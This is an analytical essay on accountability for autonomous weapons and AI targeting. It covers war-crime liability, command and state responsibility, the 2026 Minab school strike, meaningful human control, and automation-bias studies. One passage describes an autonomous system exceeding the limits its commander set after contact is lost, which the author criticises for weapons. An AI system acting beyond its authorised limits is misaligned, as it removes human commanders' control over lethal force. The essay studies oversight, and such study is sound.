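One such accident is not enough to support Sparrow's argument, because he objects only to weapons for which such accidents are typical. They are unlikely to be typical of the depot gun. Even after 6,000 trials without an error, the gun's error rate could still be nearly one in 2,000. If 20,000 people a year walked past the gun, it might kill almost ten of them at that rate. A commander who knew these figures could foresee that some people might die, though not which ones, and would be responsible for leaving the gun on.

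## Liability of commanders, developers and states

A court might acquit a commander of a war crime even if the commander was morally responsible for leaving an autonomous gun on, because criminal liability depends on what the accused intended and knew. The victims' families could also bring claims against the gun's makers or the state, but those claims have to meet different legal tests. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so lawyers have to argue from cases about older weapons.

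### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime under Article 8 to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that it was connected with an armed conflict, but does not have to prove that anyone died. Article 30 also requires intent and knowledge, so the accused must have meant to attack and must have known that the people under attack were civilians.

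Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the physical part of the crime, even if the software picks the target or malfunctions, just as a gunner whose shell goes astray has still fired it. This seems right, and it means a trial would mostly concern the accused's state of mind.

The ICC would probably acquit the commander of the ammunition depot, whose gun killed a farmer because its software mistook his spade for a rifle. The commander wanted to stop armed intruders and did not know that the gun would fire at a civilian. Knowing that it might is not enough for a conviction. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) states that Article 30 excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. The court reaffirmed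 this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

The more people pass an autonomous gun, the harder it is for its commander to deny intending to kill civilians. If the gun wrongly shoots one passer-by in 2,000 and 20 people pass one evening, it has about a 1 percent chance of killing anyone, so the commander can sincerely expect no deaths. But if 20,000 people pass over a year, the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 20,000. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which arguably covers deaths this predictable. The commander might still escape conviction, because ICC judges held in an early ruling in Katanga's case in 2008 that the crime of attacking civilians mainly covers people who want to hit them.

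Under Additional Protocol I, a prosecutor must prove that an attack on civilians caused death or serious injury, but may not have to prove that the attacker knew they were civilians. Article 85 requires that the attack be made "wilfully". When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the general who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, in 2003, it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Gaeta explains that the judges required intention for the attack itself, but only recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians. On this reading, a depot commander who read a report about the gun's trouble with spades and left the gun on beside a farm path could be guilty, but one who carelessly failed to read the report might not be, because negligence falls short of recklessness.

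Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law at the Asser Institute, examined this difference in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). Bo thinks that a standard including recklessness would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack, but concludes that even this standard would fail in most cases where people and machines work together. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and working through a machine changes what people are aware of. An operator who sees only the label "rifle" may never suspect that the object is a spade. Extending the Rome Statute to recklessness would therefore help to convict commanders who ignore warnings, but not operators who trust a system that usually works.

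Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute may also differ over someone who fails to stop a weapon. For example, an officer might launch a munition to hunt tanks, see it turn towards a bus and not press the abort button. Some legal systems treat such a failure as equivalent to an act, but according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), this seems to apply only to crimes that require a particular result. Article 85 of the Protocol requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute's crime consists of directing the attack, so the officer may be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Statute. This matters more as people move from firing weapons to supervising them, and Bo expects failures of oversight to become the main subject of such trials.

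### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes that their troops commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove four things:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the ICC can try.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
3. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.
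4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Some lawyers want to apply this article to autonomous weapons because its "should have known" standard is much lower than the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. Under that standard, a commander who neglected to read the gun's test results might well be at fault. But the article holds commanders responsible for their forces, and Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that a gun cannot be part of anyone's forces in this sense.

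ICC judges listed signs of effective control in 2016, at the trial of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, whom the appeal judges later acquitted. The signs include the power to give orders, promote and discipline people, start investigations and withdraw forces from the fighting. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue for extending command responsibility to machines. According to Spadaro, they argue that a commander can withdraw a weapon or limit its area, targets and time, much as with soldiers. Spadaro replies that commanders make these decisions about every weapon, including weapons such as howitzers that nobody considers subordinates.

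A machine also cannot commit a crime in the full sense, because it cannot form an intention. Buchan and Tsagourias think a superior can be liable if the machine carries out the physical act, such as firing on civilians. They can point to cases in which a soldier escapes punishment because of mental illness but the superior may still be liable for failing to prevent the killing. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional among people, whereas a machine could never have the required intention. Spadaro has the better argument under present law, because Article 28 refers to crimes rather than harmful events.

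The requirement that commanders prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes only partly fits autonomous weapons. A commander can prevent a killing by switching the weapon off, but cannot punish it or send it for trial. Spadaro infers from this that the commander and the weapon are not superior and subordinate. The duties to prevent and to punish are separate, however, which weakens this inference. If a soldier kills civilians and dies the same day, his commander cannot punish him but may still be guilty of failing to stop him.

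Command responsibility applies when a person commits a crime with an autonomous weapon. If a lieutenant sets a gun to fire on people the lieutenant knows are refugees, a colonel who should have known of the plan and did nothing may also be guilty. But if the lieutenant honestly expects the gun to fire only on enemy soldiers, there may be no crime by a subordinate for which the colonel could be held responsible.

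### Programmers and manufacturers

A programmer who writes a gun's software years before a war is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime. Such crimes need a link to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, without a particular conflict in mind. Bo sees a larger role for programmers because deciding in advance much of what a weapon will do gives them some control over it after delivery. A prosecutor would still have to show that they foresaw the crime. Gaeta also suggests treating the duty to review new weapons as binding on the individuals who carry it out. A reviewer who seriously neglected that duty might then be criminally liable, though no court has accepted this.

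Suppliers can be guilty of aiding a crime. In 1946, a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying the poison gas that the SS used at Auschwitz. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it made into mustard gas. Both courts found that the sellers knew what the buyer was doing. A company that sells an army a gun to guard depots has no such knowledge. If the company kept sending software updates after learning that the army was using its guns to shoot demonstrators in an occupied town, its managers would be at greater risk of conviction. The Yugoslav tribunal required only that a helper know of the crime and contribute substantially to it. The Rome Statute, which governs the ICC, requires that the helper act for the purpose of making the crime easier, and it does not allow the court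 to try companies.

Product liability looks more promising because the victim of a defective product often does not have to prove that its maker intended harm, or even that the maker was careless. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) nevertheless found significant obstacles to civil as well as criminal claims over these weapons. In the United States, one of the biggest comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a Supreme Court case of 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

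- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A maker that told the army about the spades would therefore have a good defence. Sparrow makes a similar moral argument, that programmers who warn an army pass the responsibility to it. But in law the family may then be unable to sue the army either. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the 290 dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992, because American law bars suits over the combat activities of American forces in wartime. Courts have since disagreed about whether contractors who break their contracts or disobey military orders share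 this protection.

### State responsibility

A state can be held responsible without proof that it had a guilty mind. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so their conduct is attributable to it even if they exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

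Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that the existing rules on state responsibility cover autonomous weapons, because a commander's decision to authorise a weapon's use connects the state to the results. If armies ever field weapons that can rewrite their own rules beyond a set framework, Pacholska adds, it might be fairer to treat the machines as agents of the state. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin thinks the link between human conduct and the breach may already be too weak when nobody can intervene after launch. Gaeta replies that an attack by a state's armed forces belongs to the state whatever weapon they use. Gaeta's view is more convincing, since a state could otherwise reduce its liability by buying weapons that its army could not control.

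As Pacholska says, the more serious difficulty is how the law treats mistakes, a problem that predates AI. Some lawyers hold that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule of distinction. If they are right, a state whose well-tested autonomous gun mistakenly shoots a farmer has broken no rule and owes his family nothing. Gaeta holds that an attack on civilians breaches the rule even if the mistake was reasonable. The Rendulic rule does not settle this disagreement, because it concerns a commander's criminal guilt, and a state can owe compensation for an act that is not a crime.

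A state might also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to meet its obligations. Pacholska accepts this defence for a simple mechanical failure but not necessarily for a design flaw. Gaeta doubts that cases involving autonomous weapons will often meet its strict conditions. The depot gun's error with spades would not meet them, because its testers had seen the error before.

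Victims have trouble getting compensation even when a state is clearly responsible. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and both sides must have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for Nazi war crimes, because a state is immune in foreign courts for what its armed forces do in war. In the courts of the state that carried out the attack, a rule against combat claims may block victims' lawsuits, and the military may withhold the evidence as secret.

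States sometimes pay compensation. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo 325 million dollars for the harm done by its occupation, more than 16 years after finding it responsible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. Iran had taken that case to the ICJ, so the families depended on a government willing to pursue it.

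### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 to fill the gap with "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the person responsible owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof wanted states to be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war involving autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove intent or carelessness. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. Spadaro quotes her view that convicting commanders for a weapon's actions would be unjust if they can neither predict nor punish those actions. War torts would avoid this injustice by requiring the state to pay compensation.

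Governments have accepted strict liability for other dangerous machines. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the spacecraft causes on the ground, regardless of fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

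War torts would give armies a financial reason to buy more reliable weapons and use them where there are fewer people. The sums might be too small to matter to a rich state, which could treat them as the price of killing civilians. A state fighting for survival would be unlikely to pay its enemy's citizens during the war, and many armed groups could not pay at all. A family could also receive compensation without learning who had made the fatal decision. Even so, war torts would help the family of a farmer killed even though everyone had taken proper care, which neither criminal law nor a fault-based claim can do. The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to the proposal.

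### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) puts the dead at 175 or more, many of them children. Other counts are as low as about 150.

In the Minab strike, people used software to help them decide what to attack, and Tomahawk cruise missiles flew to the coordinates they chose. It was not an autonomous-weapon strike, but it is still a useful test of accountability, because holding someone to account should be easier when a person has picked the target.

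The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures show that a wall separated it from the base by September 2016. According to *The New York Times*, whose reporting Kumar summarises, officers at US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reuters found years of public material about the school online.

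How far AI contributed is less clear. In March, Bo said in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that human error seemed to be the key factor. American forces had used the Maven targeting system, which ran Anthropic's Claude, elsewhere in the campaign, but may not have used it for this strike. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed old satellite pictures, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). These officials were closer to the evidence than Bo, but outsiders cannot check their account until the Pentagon publishes the review.

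President Trump at first denied that the United States was responsible for the Iranian school strike. By 30 March the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, according to Rona (2026) in *The Iranian School Strike*. A general from outside the chain of command led an inquiry. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). *Newsweek* reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released them. Nobody is publicly known to have faced charges or discipline.

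An ICC trial is unlikely because neither country belongs to the court, and the officers apparently did not know the building was a school. Neither country has ratified Additional Protocol I, so a prosecutor relying on recklessness would have to use customary law. More than 100 international law experts in the United States said in April that the strike probably broke the laws of war, and that it could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Bo went further, arguing that the failures were so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny at least accepting the risk. That conclusion may be premature, because if nobody looked at a recent picture, the staff may have been grossly negligent without knowing they were endangering a school. To show recklessness, investigators would need evidence that someone knew the data were old and used them anyway.

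American military law makes a war crimes charge even less likely. According to Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, the armed forces generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately, and their criminal code contains no specific war crimes. After American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military admitted that some personnel had broken the laws of war. It denied that the strikes were war crimes, saying the term is typically reserved for intentional acts, and the personnel involved faced only minor discipline. A legal analysis quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) suggests a more realistic charge under Article 92 of the military code, which punishes neglect of duty and does not require intent to hit a school.

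The United States could also owe reparation as a state, whether or not it convicts anyone. Kumar notes that after such strikes it has usually made *ex gratia* payments, without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet international standards of compensation.

Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, argues that an accountability gap counts against them only if it is larger than the existing gap with human soldiers. The school strike in Minab supports his argument insofar as it shows that the existing gap is very large, but Bo objects that nobody should accept that gap as inevitable. Whether autonomy would widen the gap depends partly on records. If a weapon had selected the school by itself, investigators would have had no targeting officer to question about that choice. But the weapon might have logged which pictures it used and how old they were, which would help investigators if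 the military kept the log and let them see it.

### One shooting under each form of liability

Suppose two states are at war, and one guards its border with an autonomous gun. Several hundred unarmed people walk towards the fence carrying flags, and the gun kills 12 of them. In one version, the commander knows they are civilians and switches the gun on to stop them. In the other, the commander has left it on to repel soldiers, despite having read test results showing that it sometimes mistakes flagpoles for rifles.

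| Form of liability | The commander meant to shoot the crowd | The gun mistook flagpoles for rifles |
|---|---|---|
| War crime under the Rome Statute | Guilty | Probably not guilty, because recklessness is not enough |
| Grave breach of Additional Protocol I | Guilty | Guilty if the court counts recklessness as wilful and finds the commander reckless |
| Command responsibility of the commander's superior | Guilty if the superior should have known of the plan and failed to act | Probably not guilty under the Rome Statute, because no subordinate committed a crime under it |
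| Aiding a crime, by the gun's developers | Guilty only if they knew of the plan and helped, and at the ICC only if that was their purpose | Not guilty |
| Product liability of the manufacturer | Unlikely, because the gun did what the commander wanted | Possible, but in the United States the contractor defence or the bar on combat claims may defeat it |
| State responsibility | The state owes reparation | The state probably owes reparation, since a mistake its tests had predicted is hard to call reasonable |
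| War torts, if states adopted them | The state pays | The state pays, and the families need not prove fault |

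## Meaningful human control and whether supervision works

Liability for a killing by an autonomous weapon is hard to establish, largely because no person chose the victim. Many governments and campaigners would therefore require meaningful human control, by which they mean that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be answerable for it. They hope this will prevent wrongful killings and identify who must answer for those that happen, but they use the phrase for several quite different arrangements.

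### Origins of the phrase

The British NGO Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy. A month earlier, a defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 British doctrine note said that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system correctly applied the rules on attacks. If the minister's promise was compatible with that note, "human control" could mean very little.

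The group therefore asked Britain to commit to *meaningful* control over individual attacks, and set out three requirements. Planners and operators must have enough information about the target area, why each target was proposed, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

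Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at an early meeting in Geneva, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Others began to leave out the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over the system's critical functions or over each attack. These readings lead to very different rules for a gun used to guard a border and a drone used to hunt fighters in a town.

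### Approving each strike

On the strictest reading of meaningful human control, a person must approve every strike shortly before it happens. A weapon that needs this approval is not autonomous in the ordinary sense, so the rule would in effect ban autonomous weapons. It would still allow remotely controlled guns and decision-support systems.

If a human had to approve each attack, a soldier at a border would look at each person the gun had detected and decide whether to shoot, as the operators of Israel's Sentry Tech guns do. A drone over a town would send back pictures of the man it had found and circle until an operator answered.

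Human approval helps with distinction when the machine's mistake is visible on the screen, because the operator may notice that a supposed rifle is a flagpole. It does not help if the operator's orders are unlawful. Soldiers at the Gaza fence chose every target, and the UN commission still found reasonable grounds to believe that nearly all the shootings it examined were unlawful. Approval does more for accountability, because it identifies someone who decided to kill a particular person. But an operator who trusted a wrong label may not have known enough to be guilty of a crime.

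### Being able to stop a strike

A looser rule lets the weapon choose a target and fire unless a supervisor objects. Drawing on two earlier surveys, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four common requirements in definitions of meaningful human control: operators must have training and clear information; they must have a way to intervene and enough time to do so; the system must be predictable and well tested; and a framework of accountability must cover its whole life, from design to retirement.

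Time is the hardest of these to provide. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to examine a person on a screen, a gun that selects a new target every two seconds will select five in that time. A border gun facing a crowd would therefore have to announce each target and pause before firing. In a town, a supervisor watching ten drones, each proposing one target a minute, would have six seconds for each proposal.

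Civilians are better protected when a supervisor must approve strikes than when the supervisor can only stop them. A weapon that requires approval will not fire if the supervisor is distracted or the communications link fails, but one that fires unless stopped will. The supervisor is also less accountable for a strike they only failed to stop, and the Rome Statute may not make that failure a war crime.

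### Limits set beforehand

People can also control a weapon before launch by deciding what kinds of target it may strike, in what area and for how long. Crews control the Phalanx largely in this way. Article 36 argued in 2013 that such limits are not enough by themselves, because nobody would send out an autonomous weapon without setting some. It accepted that one attack may include several targets, but objected to one launch covering several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

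A commander could limit a border gun to armoured vehicles, or keep it off until observers had confirmed an armed assault and seen no civilians within range. Either limit would protect a crowd of marchers, but the second works only if someone watches the ground before switching the gun on. In a town, limits on area and time protect civilians much less, because fighters and civilians use the same streets at the same hours. If a drone were searching for fighters there, the commander could restrict it to objects such as rocket launchers, but it would then no longer be searching for the fighters themselves.

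Limits set in advance therefore address distinction mostly by keeping weapons away from places where they would fail to tell civilians from combatants. They also make clear who is accountable, if the commander who set them knew how the weapon behaves.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person's presence does not amount to control. An operator may be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", or may not understand what the system can do. The two philosophers start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control their actions if the way they decide responds to reasons and is truly their own. They adapt it into two conditions for machines:

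1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands it and their own responsibility for it.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. In one experiment, image-recognition software learned to separate wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A border gun might likewise spare every civilian in its trials because the actors playing them wore bright clothes. To meet the tracking condition, the gun would have to not fire when unarmed people came in dark clothes, at dusk or in a panic, and still respond to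 soldiers attacking across the same ground.

To meet the tracking condition, a drone searching a town for fighters would have to track whether a man is taking part in hostilities. In cases like that of the two rifle thieves, the pictures do not show the deciding fact, so the drone cannot meet the condition, however accurately it recognises rifles.

Tracing resembles how people judge a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a commander who cannot stop a gun may be responsible for switching it on without asking how it had performed in tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must enable users to make such checks.

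Tracking and tracing address both distinction and accountability, but it is hard to verify that a system meets these conditions. Nobody can test it in every situation it might face, and the theory doesn't specify how often it must respond correctly. Under the theory, the reasons it responds to may also be those of a lawmaker or designer rather than the operator. The theory allows that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. A gun that carried out a government's policy of shooting demonstrators might therefore count as being under such control, unless one first decides that the policy is not a *relevant moral* reason.

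### The American standard and "meaningful human command"

The United States avoids the word "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that the aim is for weapons to do what their users intend. Manual control may not serve that aim, since a guided missile hits its intended target more reliably than a manually aimed gun.

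Under this standard, an officer could judge in advance that anyone crossing a closed strip at night would be an enemy soldier, and then leave the border gun to fire. A commander could judge that a drone's target profile was good enough for a particular town. The law on attacks would still apply, and the directive separately requires testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. But the standard itself does not require anyone to look at the target or be able to stop the strike. It helps with accountability because it ties the decision to a named commander, but it helps with distinction only as far as that commander's judgement is sound. Hepworth and colleagues note that the Geneva expert group now combines the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

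Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with *command*. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, introduced "meaningful human command" in 2023. She proposed that commanders leave machines instructions like those patients write in case they can no longer speak for themselves. The 2026 version borrows from mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them work out how. A commander would give the machine a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk.

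Their example is an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to request guidance if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns.

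Hepworth and colleagues treat exceeding limits after losing contact as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. A drone that did the same would be far more dangerous. If its orders covered one district and a suspect walked into the next, it might follow him into streets the commander had excluded because of the people living there. A border gun told to "stop the attackers" would have to decide whether a crowd counted as attackers. Command also does little to resolve the legal problem of accountability, because a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent a subordinate's crimes, but a machine is not a subordinate in that sense. For weapons, command is safe only if some limits are absolute, which makes it much the same as setting limits beforehand.

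### Experiments on automation bias

Supervision depends on the supervisor noticing the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

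Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they saw ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance was 25 percent among people with a little more background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but changing an answer is not always a mistake, since half the advice was correct. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, hardly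 better than guessing, so listening to advice was often sensible.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

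| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with an AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with an AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been through extensive testing. This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were all American, answered three years later and knew more about AI. The statistical model could account for only some of these differences.

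Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups reject correct advice far too often, but the figures in the last row probably do not show that. If about half the advice was correct, 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected about 90 percent of the correct advice, and so followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to change it.

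The imagined classifier that searched 10,000 people for 50 fighters produced about 47 correct flags and 199 false ones. For a rough calculation, suppose that reviewers approve every correct flag and, like the cadets, 8.3 percent of the false ones. They would approve strikes on about 17 civilians instead of 199, and 74 percent of the approved targets would be fighters. With the public's error rate, they would approve strikes on about 36 civilians, and the share of fighters would drop to 57 percent.

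Real reviewers could easily do worse. The participants could see the decisive features in the picture, which a reviewer looking for members of an armed group often cannot. They also committed to an answer before hearing from the AI, whereas users of decision-support systems usually see the machine's proposal first. Nobody tested whether the participants would notice a danger that the AI had failed to mention. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so they may supervise a more reliable weapon less carefully.

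### The Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, even though its trained crews could intervene. In March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a missile struck a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot system had mistaken friendly aircraft for incoming missiles, and the equipment that should have identified them as friendly also failed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank that published Army psychologist John Hawley's study of the Patriot, attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn add that crews habitually left the system on its automated settings. According to Brookings, another Washington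 think tank, automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it had they worked.

The rarity of real targets made the crews' task much harder. A Pentagon advisory board cited by Brookings counted nine missile attacks that the Patriots might have countered in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms against nine real ones. The same board called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews, but a system that stops missiles well can still be unsafe when most of the aircraft around it are friendly. The crews could intervene, but that did not remove the danger, because they had little time and relied on the machine for most of their information.

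### Lavender

Israel's Lavender is a decision-support system, so people approve the strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an account of it by the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing anonymous intelligence officers. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* summarises the account, in which Lavender had reportedly identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10 percent. Fortune (2024) adds that the army had previously allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative. According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target just to make sure that it was a man.

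At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong. Checking that the target is male would reveal that a woman had been listed by mistake, but not that a man had never joined an armed group.

The Israeli military denied much of this. According to The Washington Times (2024), it told reporters that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must examine each target independently. In a statement carried by International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, but says outsiders cannot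 fully check the claims without access to the systems. The conflicting accounts of how targets were checked are easier to reconcile than those of whether such a system was used, because an army can order independent examinations that its officers then skip.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. They read later press coverage as showing that commanders had decided how much confidence they required before a strike, and that Lavender was used within those rules. If the original reports are right, people approved each strike but had little control over it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision was how much error commanders had accepted in advance, and even careful reviewers could have caught only mistakes visible in the evidence they had.

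### Vague wording and nominal approval

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a legal rule. A government that wants a person to approve every strike and one that only wants limits set beforehand can both endorse it. Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure discussion. The laws of war also use open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive". That is a fair defence of the phrase as a starting point, but soldiers have applied those older terms for decades and can check how manuals and courts interpret them. A new rule would have to state who must do what and when.

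The Lavender reports illustrate another objection, that human approval can be a formality. Article 36 (2015) anticipated this, writing that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. To make approval meaningful, armies could show reviewers the evidence and have them record a judgement before revealing the machine's answer, as the experiments did. They could limit how many targets each person reviews in an hour. They could also add known civilians to the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers approve, which would provide a way to measure whether control is meaningful.

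Adding explanations to the screen may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they make people verify the output themselves. Simplistic or very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. An army must also make these design choices early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends that officials certify designs before awarding a contract.

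### Speed and jamming

Hepworth and colleagues object that human control sacrifices the speed that armies buy autonomous weapons for, and that it depends on radio links an enemy will jam. The objection about speed is strong for missile defence, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds. But a marcher walking towards a fence takes about three and a half minutes to cover 300 metres, and a drone over a town can often circle while someone looks at its images. Speed therefore matters most against targets that are easy to distinguish from civilians, and limits set in advance may be enough for those.

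Armies also create some of the time pressure through their own choices. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time to excuse poor checks. This seems right for planned strikes on people. It is less convincing when an enemy is already shooting and a slower army would lose soldiers, since the law requires only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances.

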